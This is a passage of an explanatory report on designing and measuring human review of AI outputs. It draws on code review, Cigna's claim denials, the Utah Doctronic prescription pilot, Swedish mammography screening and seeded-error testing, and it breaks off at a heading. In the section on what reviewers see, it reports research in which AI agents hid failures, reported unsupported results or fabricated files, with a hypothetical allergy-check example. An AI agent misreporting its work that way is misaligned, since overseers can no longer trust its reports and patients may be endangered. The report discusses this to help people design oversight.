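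Neither He and colleagues nor Duma and colleagues tested whether it is. Duma and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of more than 22,000 AI review comments, which found that developers were more likely to change their code when a comment included a specific suggestion. This is some evidence that the comments were useful, though developers can also accept bad suggestions. They also cite a 2024 study in which automated reviewers handled simple changes more reliably than changes that required an understanding of the wider codebase. The tools have improved since then, but changes that depend on the wider codebase are also where an experienced colleague has the most to add.

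An 84% coverage rate could therefore be a gain or a loss. Almost any working reviewer is better than a tired engineer who approves without reading. But an automated reviewer that sees only the code may miss an important error that an engineer could catch by knowing why the payment system has a strange exception for one customer.

### Signing insurance denials at Cigna

In many US states, a doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. Former Cigna doctors said they signed the refusals in batches without opening patients' files. Cigna allotted four minutes on its internal dashboards to a different kind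 of decision, whether to approve a treatment in advance, according to a later article reposted by the doctors' organisation PNHP. At that pace, the 300,000 refusals would have taken 20,000 hours.

ProPublica describes the system, called PxDx for "procedure to diagnosis", as software that picked out claims that didn't match Cigna's list of accepted tests and treatments for particular illnesses. Nothing in that description involves learning from data, so PxDx was not AI in the modern sense, and Cigna (2025) denies in a court filing that it is even an "algorithm". The case is still relevant here because the doctors' signatures would be equally weak evidence of review if a language model had chosen the claims.

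Cigna could refuse so many claims only because the review took almost no time, so volume did not simply overwhelm a review that had once worked. Former executives told ProPublica that refusing a claim after a nurse and a doctor had reviewed it could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. A proper review would probably have cost more.

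Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the system sped up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody was denied care because the reviews took place after treatment. The reporting doesn't establish how many refusals were wrong. The number of appeals would be a poor measure of this, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

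Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. The judge dismissed part of the case in March 2025 because some claims came too late and three plaintiffs lacked standing to argue that PxDx had been used against them, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. A court filing, *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), records that another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, that the remaining two want to represent other patients as well, and that trial is set for November 30, 2027. No trial has yet settled whether the doctors' reviews were lawful. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

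### Why the target doesn't show the loss

A count of merged changes is the same whether three people read each change or nobody did. If a reviewer stops a bad change, the count falls by one. So when the software company reported in April 2026 that it had doubled its output, the figure it used did not reflect the fall in human review.

Faster writing also means that anyone with an output target gives up more output for each hour of review. Suppose an engineer takes four hours to write a change and one hour to review a colleague's. The engineer could write one change in the time four reviews take. If AI cuts the writing time to one hour, each review takes as long as writing a change, so the engineer gains four times as much output as before by approving a colleague's work unread.

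Review can suffer without anyone gaming the target. Researchers checked whether developers had split their work into smaller changes to raise the count, and found that changes had instead become larger. Features and bug fixes also grew faster than routine maintenance, so as far as the researchers could tell, the developers were doing real work.

Organisations can also set targets for the reviewers themselves. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients’ Cases…* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes pressure in a part of the company's work that involved neither PxDx nor AI. Debby Day, a doctor there, checked patients' records and read medical studies before refusing a request. In one case, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, who needed an epilepsy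 evaluation. Day corrected the mistake, which would almost certainly have led to a refusal. She cleared fewer cases than many colleagues, and she said that in late 2020 her bosses told her to work faster or risk losing her job. In a count of completed cases, the file she corrected and a refusal that a colleague had copied and pasted would each count as one.

Cigna said the four minutes on its dashboards was the average time its doctors took, while Day and others said it was a maximum. If every doctor has to stay below the current average, the average falls, and next month's limit may fall too.

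### Early signs

A manager can often see signs in ordinary records that review is becoming less thorough, before any serious error comes to light. Each sign can also have an innocent explanation, which is worth checking before blaming the reviewers.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| The reviews recorded would take more hours than the reviewers worked | The cases have become simpler |
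| Silent approvals rise with volume, but written comments don't | The system's outputs have improved |
| The average wait falls, but not for cases that get a written comment | Managers chose to send low-risk cases on a faster route |
| Reviewers approve many cases within seconds of each other | They read the cases first and recorded the decisions together |
| Reviewers reject a smaller share of outputs on busy days | Busy days bring easier cases |
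| The reviewers who find the most problems rank lowest for productivity | They get the hardest cases |

Comparing busy and quiet days is especially useful because it doesn't require knowing which diagnoses were correct. Suppose DocBot's reviewers reject 6% of diagnoses on days with 300 patients and 2% on days with 500. If the patients are similar, DocBot's error rate is unlikely to be two-thirds lower on the busy days, so the reviewers are probably looking less closely.

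An organization can compare the hours before the system is running. The hospital group could have multiplied 400 diagnoses by 12 minutes before it signed the contract. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside their targets for output, and decide in advance which changes may go through without human review.

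## Designing the review: which outputs, which reviewers, what they see

An organisation that knows how many reviews it can carry out must still decide which outputs to review, whether to review them before or after they take effect, who reviews them, and what the reviewers see.

### Which outputs

Suppose a later version of DocBot makes 10,000 diagnoses a month across a hospital group and gets 2% of them wrong, which is 200 errors. The group's doctors have time for 500 reviews, and they catch 75% of the errors they see. If they review 500 cases at random, they see about ten errors and catch seven or eight. If a routing rule instead picks 500 cases that contain 40% of the errors, they see 80 and catch 60.

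Routing can also decide whether review helps at all. If the doctors wrongly change 5% of the correct diagnoses they review, the override formula gives these results:

| Cases reviewed | Errors corrected | Correct diagnoses spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000, if the group could afford it | 150 | 490 | −340 |
| A random 500 | 7.5 | 24.5 | −17 |
| A routed 500 | 60 | 21 | +39 |

Only routing improves accuracy, because 16% of the routed diagnoses are wrong, compared with 2% overall. Doctors may well change more correct diagnoses to wrong ones when cases are uncertain, but routed review would do net harm only if they did this to more than 14% of the correct diagnoses they reviewed.

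People asked to oversee a system often try to check everything. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often checked every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for points the AI had awarded wrongly or concentrated on borderline grades. These were design workshops with very few people, so they are better evidence of how the work feels than of how many errors each approach finds.

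#### Routing by risk and uncertainty

The simplest routing rule is a list of triggers. A second Utah pilot for prescription renewals, run by the company Legion, uses such a list. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the AI must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, or signs of mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person. The list is easy to audit, but every trigger except the patient's request depends on the AI detecting it. If the AI never asks about pregnancy and the patient never mentions it, the pregnancy won't send the case to a clinician.

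A rule can also send reviewers the cases in which the system is least confident. The EDPS briefing warns against assuming that a system will hand over unusual cases by itself, because it may detect high uncertainty and still continue unless someone has built in a way for it to stop. Even when a system does hand over these cases, this helps reviewers find errors only if the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

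Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measure this with a number called the AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means that confidence is useless and 1 means that it separates right from wrong perfectly. They assume that the scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, on a suitable scale. Under that assumption, the AUC determines how many of DocBot's 200 errors are among its 500 least confident diagnoses:

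| AUC | Share of errors in the 500 routed cases | Errors the doctors catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 7 or 8 |
| 0.7 | 18% | about 26 |
| 0.85 | 40% | 60 |
| 0.95 | 70% | about 106 |

The 40% in the example therefore requires an AUC of about 0.85. On the questions about deception that Xu and colleagues studied, the AI's confidence predicted its errors no better than chance, so sending reviewers the answers with the lowest confidence would have found no more errors than sending them a random sample.

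A good rule is also based on how much harm an error would do. If a diagnosis of eczema has a 10% chance of being wrong and an error would cost $500, the expected loss is $50. If a diagnosis of indigestion has a 1% chance of being a missed heart attack and that error would cost $200,000, the expected loss is $2,000. A rule based only on confidence would send the eczema case to a doctor before the indigestion case.

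#### Reviewing only irreversible actions

An organisation can require human approval for only an AI agent's irreversible actions. If a programmer receives sixty permission requests a day and takes about two minutes to consider each one carefully, reviewing them all takes two hours. If only two of those requests are for irreversible actions, reviewing just those two takes about four minutes.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what an agent may do without asking. They also suggest letting it finish a logical unit of work before showing all the changes together, which makes related actions easier to judge. Both methods reduce approval fatigue, but they depend on someone correctly listing the actions that don't need approval. For example, an agent could copy customer records into a temporary folder and later make that folder public. It could reverse either step, but nobody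 can reverse the leak once a stranger has downloaded the records.

### Why the group still needs a random sample

If doctors review only routed cases, they learn nothing about the rest. They would catch the same 60 errors whether the other 9,500 diagnoses contained 120 errors or 1,200. The group can't know the 40% figure without checking some of the cases that the rule leaves out.

The group could therefore keep 400 reviews for routed cases and use 100 for a random sample of the others. Under the same assumptions, the doctors would catch about 54 errors among the 400 and one in the sample, for a total of 55 instead of 60.

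One month's sample of 100 cases is too small to reveal much. The 9,600 unrouted cases contain about 129 errors, so doctors would find an average of one error a month, and none in more than a third of months. After a year they would have found about 12 errors in 1,200 cases. Doctors catch only 75% of the errors they see, a rate the group has to measure separately, so the sample probably contained 16. That implies about 128 errors a month among the unrouted cases, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 65 to 225. The estimate is rough, but the group could conclude from it that its rule misses more errors than it finds.

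Doctors should be slow to override diagnoses in this sample, because nearly 99% of them are right. The group could have doctors record their verdicts and ask a second doctor to settle any disagreement before anyone changes a patient's treatment.

### Before or after the output takes effect

Reviewing outputs before they take effect can prevent harm, but it causes delays. In medical diagnosis, for example, every patient has to wait, including those whose diagnosis is right. Reviewing outputs afterwards avoids the wait, but it is safe only if someone can find and reverse an error before it does serious damage.

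Whether to review an output before or after it is issued depends on the output as much as on the system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists both vitamin C and the blood thinner rivaroxaban among the drugs Doctronic may renew. A mistaken renewal of vitamin C can usually wait for a monthly audit, but a patient who has started bleeding on rivaroxaban needs attention sooner. Yet the agreement moves all the drugs from prior review to later review at the same time, once a set number of patients have used the service. A more cautious schedule would move the vitamins first and keep the blood thinners under prior review for longer.

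The group should also set a deadline for any later review. A doctor who checks a 90-day renewal within a day has time to call the patient, but by the time of a monthly audit the patient may have taken 30 doses.

### Who reviews

Faas and colleagues describe four conditions that an overseer must meet, taken from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, enough self-control to do the job (which an exhausted person may lack), and the motivation to do it properly. A specialist with no authority would therefore not qualify, and neither would a manager with full authority but no medical training.

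How much medical knowledge the overseer needs depends on the goal. Gaube and colleagues list three goals, in increasing order of difficulty: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it to do better than either could alone. A trained overseer who isn't a doctor can notice that DocBot has stopped working, or that its rate of heart diagnoses has doubled. Finding a plausible but wrong diagnosis usually takes a doctor. But a doctor may know little about how AI systems fail, so the group may want both kinds of overseer.

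#### Two reviewers

Two doctors who each independently catch 75% of errors would together catch about 94%. But reviewing each case twice means the group can cover only 250 cases. The 250 diagnoses with the lowest confidence contain about 55 errors, and pairs of doctors would catch about 52 of them, compared with the 60 that single reviewers catch in 500 cases. Pairs would catch even fewer if both doctors tended to miss the same errors.

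A second doctor is more useful on the cases that the first doctor wants to change. The second doctor's main job is to stop changes that are mistakes. In the routed example, the first doctor wants to change about 81 cases a month, of which 60 are corrections and 21 are mistakes.

#### A separate AI checker

An AI checker can read all 10,000 diagnoses and send doctors the ones it disputes. It is then another routing rule, and the group should judge it by how many errors it sends to the doctors. It may miss the same things DocBot misses, as systems that read the same record often do. Mitchell and colleagues suggest automated checks for properties that require no judgement, such as whether a dose exceeds the permitted maximum. An ordinary program can run these checks without being trained on DocBot's training data.

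#### Reviewers with something to gain

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that reviewers should not benefit from approving the output. The physicians who agreed with 91% of Doctronic's recommended renewals worked for Doctronic, which wants to reach the phases with less review. This gives outsiders good reason to want a second opinion, though it doesn't mean the physicians' judgements were wrong. Fierce Healthcare reports that Utah's AI office has started an independent review, and a State of Utah presentation lists third-party validation of the reported data among the changes to the pilot.

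### A tested design: breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence for routing comes from mammography. In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and researchers tested whether an AI could identify which ones needed both readers. They randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening (HealthDay, *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate*, 2026).

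The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

AI-supported screening found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading without AI (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026). The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening was due. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates, so the improvement didn't come from recalling more healthy women. Interim results from 2023 showed a 44% lower reading workload with AI support (ICT&Health, *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*, 2026). That reduces the average from two readings per mammogram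 to about 1.1, so only about one mammogram in eight can have had a second reader.

Interval cancers fell from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women, a difference that could be due to chance. Combined with the detection rates, these figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. AI-supported screening therefore found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer appeared before the next screening. The next screening would probably have found some of the other extra cancers, and a few might never have caused harm. However, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, women in the AI group were less likely to be diagnosed with aggressive or advanced cancer in the following two years, which suggests that some of the extra detections mattered.

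#### Why this differs from signing off DocBot's diagnoses

In the trial, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the radiologists made the decision. The AI decided only whether a second radiologist would also read it, and showed the radiologists where to look. DocBot, by contrast, makes the diagnosis first, and the doctor who signs it off has to find out whether it is wrong.

The trial shows that a screening programme can remove the second reader from most mammograms without finding fewer cancers, at least when the remaining reader has AI support. It doesn't show how often a radiologist would catch the AI's errors when reviewing its final verdict, and it doesn't justify leaving low-scoring mammograms unread. It had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. The AI both routed the mammograms and marked suspicious areas, so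 the trial also can't show which of these led to the extra cancers being found.

### What the reviewer sees

Giving the reviewer only the AI's own summary saves the most time, but it is also the riskiest choice because the summary may leave out the problem the reviewer is supposed to find.

An AI agent's report on its own work can hide a failure. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents that ran into obstacles reported unsupported results, used other sources in place of ones they couldn't reach, or fabricated files.

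A hospital agent might try to compare a patient's drugs with their allergies, fail to open the allergy file, and report that it found no conflicts. The report would be literally true, and a doctor who read nothing else would approve it, which could endanger the patient. To catch the error, the doctor needs a record that the agent didn't write, such as a list that ordinary software keeps of every file the agent tried to open and whether it succeeded. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking agents' summaries against raw logs of their actions. Full logs are often too long to read, so the display could put failed steps at the top.

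The Utah pilot has a similar weakness. Fierce Healthcare reports that in 97% of cases, at least one of Doctronic's reviewing physicians found the renewal appropriate "based on the information the AI had gathered". If the AI didn't ask about dizziness, a physician reading its notes might not realise that the patient had fallen twice that month. Under the agreement, physicians are supposed to evaluate the accuracy of the AI's history-taking, but they can't do that fully from the history alone. Phoning a few randomly chosen patients would be a better check.

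#### Showing confidence

The reviewer can also see how confident the system is. Li and Steyvers show mathematically that a less accurate AI with more informative confidence scores can lead to better decisions. Suppose DocBot is right 90% of the time but its confidence has an AUC of only 0.6. A doctor who is right 80% of the time, whatever DocBot's confidence, could take over the cases where DocBot is least confident, but this would raise accuracy only from 90% to about 90.02%. If DocBot is right 88% of the time but its confidence has an AUC of 0.85, the same doctor could raise accuracy to 91.8%.

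These figures assume that the doctor knows exactly when to switch, which few doctors would. Li and Steyvers also ran an experiment in which 110 people judged which colour of moving dots was most common, with advice from an AI. People made better decisions when the confidence scores were more informative. But this task is very different from diagnosis, so a hospital should test the effect on its own doctors before choosing a less accurate system.

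### Having doctors judge first

Doctors can avoid anchoring on DocBot's answer by recording their own first. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this partly because it leaves a record to audit. The record shows who was right when the doctor and DocBot disagreed, which the group needs to know to decide whether overrides help.

The evidence that judging first improves decisions is weaker. In the *AI Consilium* trial, AI helped doctors whether they judged before or after seeing its answer. In the seven medical studies that Campagner and colleagues collected, doctors always answered first, and where the AI was more accurate, they lost accuracy mainly by sticking to their own wrong answers. Judging first may therefore replace one bias with another. One way to limit both is to have a different doctor settle disagreements, since that doctor has no earlier answer to defend.

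A full independent diagnosis also takes longer. If it takes 30 minutes and an ordinary review takes 12, the 100 hours that cover 500 reviews would cover only 200 diagnoses. The 200 cases where DocBot is least confident contain about 49 errors, so even if doctors caught them all, they would catch fewer than the 60 they could find with ordinary reviews. Doctors could instead read the patient's record and spend two minutes writing down the most likely diagnosis and one alternative before seeing DocBot's. At 14 minutes a case, the group could still review about 430 cases a month.

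#### Asking for reasons

Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking reviewers questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" at high-stakes moments. A doctor who has to name the finding that supports a diagnosis must at least look for one. But Mitchell and colleagues don't report testing these questions on people overseeing agents, and a busy doctor could paste in the same sentence every time.

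If doctors have to explain overrides but not approvals, approving becomes the fastest way to clear the queue. That may be acceptable when most overrides are wrong, but it is a poor choice for cases that the routing rule selected because an error would be dangerous. For those, the group could ask doctors to cite one specific fact from the record whether they approve or override.

Reviewers may also dislike the extra work. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users prefer systems that do less to prevent overreliance on AI. User satisfaction is therefore a poor way to choose between review designs.

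#### Rotation and practice without AI

To limit fatigue, Mitchell and colleagues propose breaks, shared shifts for long tasks, and rotating people between work with AI and work without it. To preserve skill, they want reviewers to do the underlying task regularly without AI. Both ideas are sensible, but the evidence that reviewers lose skill is still weak, and it can't be used to determine how much practice would be enough.

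Having doctors practice without AI can harm patients if their unaided diagnoses determine treatment. The original DocBot was ten percentage points more accurate than the doctors, so diagnosing 50 patients a month without it would add about five wrong diagnoses. The group can avoid this by revealing DocBot's answer after the doctor has recorded a diagnosis but before treatment begins. If five reviewers each did this for four patients a month, they would spend about six extra hours, enough time for 30 ordinary reviews. They would also get feedback, at least on cases where the right answer soon becomes clear. This seems worth the time if the group expects to need these doctors when DocBot fails.

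### Reducing review in stages

A new system needs more review than one with a long record, so an organisation can start by reviewing everything and do less as evidence builds up. Utah's agreement with Doctronic sets out how this is supposed to work for prescription renewals:

| Phase | What physicians review |
|---|---|
| First 250 patients | Every renewal decision, before the pharmacy receives the prescription |
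| Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| From then on | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a separate analysis of escalated cases each quarter |

This shows that sampling starts only in the third phase, which settles the conflict between the accounts of the second. The pilot was still in its first phase seven months after it began.

The agreement names measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but doesn't set the scores the AI must reach. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, saying a physician was still reviewing every renewal. The Utah Department of Commerce promises in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that Doctronic must show consistent safety before each next phase, and that the state can change or cancel the pilot if it misses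 its safety benchmarks. But without a passing score, supporters and critics could disagree about whether 91% agreement is a success.

The phases also cover too few cases to rule out rare harms. If physicians found no serious error in 250 cases, the 95% upper bound on the serious error rate would be 1.2%. After 1,250 cases without one, it would be 0.24%. The sampling that follows would find rare errors slowly. If the service handled 2,000 renewals a month and one in 500 was harmful, a 5% sample would include a harmful one about once every five months.

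Changes to the system weaken the evidence further. Adam Oskowitz, a founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians had found some of its refusals too cautious. This might well help patients, but clean cases collected before the system changed would be weaker evidence about how it performs afterward.

Utah is extending the approach with three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). Outside evaluators will take part this time (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

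#### An eye test with no doctor reading the image

One medical AI has worked for years without case-by-case review. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which screens for eye damage caused by diabetes. A member of staff at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the system either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months, without a clinician having to interpret the photographs.

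The developers set pass marks before the main trial. The system had to find more than 85% of patients with the disease and clear more than 82.5% of those without it. It found about 87% and cleared about 91%, measured against the grades of a specialist reading centre that used more detailed images. Michael Abràmoff, who led the trial, had founded the company that makes the system, but setting the pass marks in advance and using outside graders left less room to interpret the results generously.

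The design also limits the damage from errors. A specialist examines everyone the system refers, so a false alarm usually leads to just one unnecessary appointment. No doctor checks the patients it clears, and the trial implies that it misses about one diseased patient in eight. But cleared patients are asked to return in a year, and the disease usually progresses slowly enough for a second test to help. DocBot has a much wider task, and a repeat test a year later would be too late for a patient whose heart attack it missed.

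#### Criteria for moving forward and going back

The hospital group could combine Utah's phases with pass marks like those in the eye trial. A possible version for DocBot is:

| What doctors review | Move to the next stage when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|
| Every diagnosis, before treatment | 3,000 cases in a row contain no severe error, and independent graders confirm it | The group stops using DocBot if severe errors are more common than with doctors alone |
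| Every diagnosis, within a day | Another 3,000 cases contain no severe error, and doctors corrected the lesser errors in time | A severe error occurs, or reviews take longer than a day |
| 400 routed cases before treatment and 100 random cases afterwards each month | This is the final stage | Doctors find four errors in one month's random sample, the routing rule misses a severe error, or the vendor changes the model |

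The numbers should depend on how much harm an error does. A run of 3,000 clean cases puts the upper bound on the severe error rate at 0.1%. If the doctors have time for 500 reviews a month, the run would take six months, and the group would have to start with only 500 patients a month. A system that makes one severe error in 10,000 cases would still fail about a quarter of its runs, because the test has to be strict enough to stop worse systems.

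The trigger of four errors is also a compromise between avoiding false alarms and detecting faults quickly. When DocBot is working normally, doctors find an average of one error in the monthly sample, and chance alone would produce four or more about once every four or five years. If a fault tripled the error rate among unrouted cases, the trigger would have only about a one-in-three chance of going off each month, so the group would probably take about three months to notice. A larger sample would reveal the fault sooner, and so would patients' complaints or a safety officer who watches for sudden changes in DocBot's diagnoses.

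Going back also requires enough doctors. Once the group has reduced review to 500 cases a month, it can't review all 10,000 the next day, and some of the doctors who used to do so may have left. It could instead cut DocBot's volume to 500 patients a month and have doctors diagnose everyone else, but that would take even more of their time. The group should decide in advance which patients would return to doctors first, and keep enough trained staff to treat them.

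## Measuring whether the review works

Doctors who review DocBot's diagnoses leave a record of approvals and rejections, but that record can't show whether the review works. Suppose they approve 990 of 1,000 diagnoses. All of these situations would produce the same 99% approval rate:

| | DocBot's errors | Errors caught | Correct diagnoses rejected | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent system, careful doctors | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
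| Poor system, inattentive doctors | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Poor system, doctors who reject one diagnosis in 100 at random | 100 | 1 | 9 | 99 |

To tell these apart, the hospital needs cases in which it already knows the diagnosis is wrong. It can create them by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real diagnoses. If it plants 60, the careful doctors should find nearly all of them, the inattentive ones about six, and the ones who reject at random one or none.

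*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if a person's approvals are a formality, an AI agent is in practice more autonomous than the company's policy states. Asking reviewers how well they are doing won't establish whether the review works. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident while missing defects, because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed them.

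### Forty-five errors out of sixty

Suppose the hospital group plants 60 errors and its doctors catch 45. The detection rate is 75%, but another 60 seeds would probably give a slightly different figure. For a detection rate *p* measured on *n* seeds, the approximate 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* = 0.75 and *n* = 60, this gives 75% ± 11 points, or roughly 64% to 86%. Because *n* is under a square root, halving the width of the interval takes four times as many seeds.

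| Interval around 75% | Seeds needed | Reviewing time at 12 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| ± 11 points | 60 | 12 hours |
| ± 5 points | about 290 | 58 hours |
| ± 3 points | about 800 | 160 hours |
| ± 2 points | about 1,800 | 360 hours |

The group has 100 hours of review a month, so 290 seeds would take more than half of one month's capacity, or about 5% of a year's. Whether it needs that many depends on what it has to decide. Sixty seeds are enough to show that the doctors catch more than half of these errors. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the catch rate from 75% to 65%, the group would need about 330 seeds before the fall and another 330 after it.

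Sixty seeds are too few to estimate any one doctor's catch rate precisely. If five doctors see 12 each and one catches nine, that doctor's true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%.

### Seeds unlike the real errors

More seeds narrow the interval, but they don't correct the estimate if the mix of seeded errors differs from the mix of real ones. Suppose the doctors catch 95% of blatant errors and 55% of subtle ones. If half the seeds are blatant, the measured detection rate is 75%. If only a fifth of DocBot's real errors are blatant, the doctors catch 63% of its real errors. Even a test with 1,800 seeds would overestimate the detection rate by about 12 percentage points.

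Research on AI systems that review scientific papers shows that the share of planted errors they catch depends heavily on which errors are planted. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors of graded severity in papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and almost every reviewing system caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. The type of error also mattered, with one system catching about half of the planted errors in numbers and in mathematics but only 9% of those in citations.

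In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper instead of inserting a mistake. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, suggests that clinicians also find omissions especially hard to spot, because they have to notice something that isn't there. A hospital that tests its doctors by planting only wrong statements in notes will therefore probably overestimate how many errors they catch.

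The safest source of seeded errors is the system's own past errors. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, auditors checked 50 AI drafts and found one that described a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. Six physicians had worked from that draft, and all but the least experienced removed the false description. Six readings of one error can't establish a detection rate, but a hospital that collected a hundred such errors would have a realistic set to seed, although the set would lack any errors its audits had missed.

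Seeds also have to be harmless if a doctor misses one. *Agent Reliability Profiles* recommends that software block test actions before they take effect. For DocBot, the simplest method is to copy old records under invented names, so that no real patient is waiting for the result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if a missed error reaches a live system, the test has become an incident. Its author tested the approval queue they relied on, and the queue failed.

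### Airport screening

Airports have used seeded errors for decades. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it had added one. If it had, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image. The idea is older than airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace it to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspection.

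Besides measuring performance, the added images give screeners more threats to find, which counteracts the tendency to miss rare targets. They also give screeners feedback that the job otherwise lacks. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports who detect less than a minimum share of the added images must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

The best evidence on the method comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, who analysed 1.2 million added images and 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them instead of luck. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long should have reliability

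*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

This formula fitted the airport's data well. In the first six months, a screener had to see 93 images for their score to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for a rough indication, and 357 to reach 0.9, which is ideal when the score affects someone's job. By the last six months the figures had doubled to 189 and 728, and no screener saw that many. Average hit rates had risen towards 90%, so scores differed too little to distinguish good screeners from very good ones. The screeners may have improved or come to recognise the images.

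Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners whose hit rates were one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing these tests. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, less than their scores on the added images would suggest. Those scores are therefore good for comparing screeners and following trends, but they overstate how many real threats screeners find.

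One reason may be that some added images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated a sample of these images and judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. But the effect on scores seems small. In a later experiment, Riz à Porta and colleagues estimated that without badly aligned images, screeners at that airport would miss 12.8% of added threats instead of 11.7%.

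A hospital can't copy the method at the same scale. Each of the group's five doctors reviews about 600 cases in six months. At the airport's rate of roughly 3%, a doctor would see 18 seeds in that time, and 100 seeds would be a sixth of the doctor's cases. The group can measure its doctors as a team, but ranking them fairly would take years.

Seeds could also lead doctors to dismiss real errors. If DocBot makes one error in 500 cases and 3% of cases are seeds, doctors will see about 15 seeds for every real error. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only in images added by the software may assume that a bag is safe once the software reports that it added nothing. They recommend using frequent covert tests in addition to the added images. A doctor might likewise treat a strange diagnosis as a test, and stop thinking about it once the software confirms that it wasn't one.

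### Six measures

The detection rate needs other measures beside it, because a doctor who rejects every diagnosis will find every seed.

| Measure | What it shows | How people can game it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate from seeded errors | How many errors of the seeded kinds reviewers catch | Managers pick easy seeds, or reviewers learn to recognise them | Making realistic seeds and spending review time on them |
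| Share of correct outputs wrongly changed | How much harm reviewers do | Reviewers approve more | Finding out who was right about each change |
| Time per review against a plausible minimum | Which reviews were too short to be real | Reviewers leave a case open while doing something else | Very little |
| Share of silent approvals | Where to look more closely | Reviewers paste in a stock comment | Very little |
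| Agreement with an independent second reading | How many real errors the reviewer missed | The second reader finds out the first verdict | A second reader's time |
| Outcomes after release | Which errors reached people | Nobody looks for harm or reports it | Following people up for months |

#### Wrong changes

In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts checked an AI system's judgements of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the errors planted in those judgements and with 10% of the correct judgements. If doctors did the same with the group's 500 routed cases, they would catch 35 of the 80 errors and wrongly question 42 correct diagnoses. The detection rate doesn't count those 42 false alarms, which are needed for the override formula. The airport data that Buser and colleagues used also had no usable count of false alarms.

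#### Time and silence

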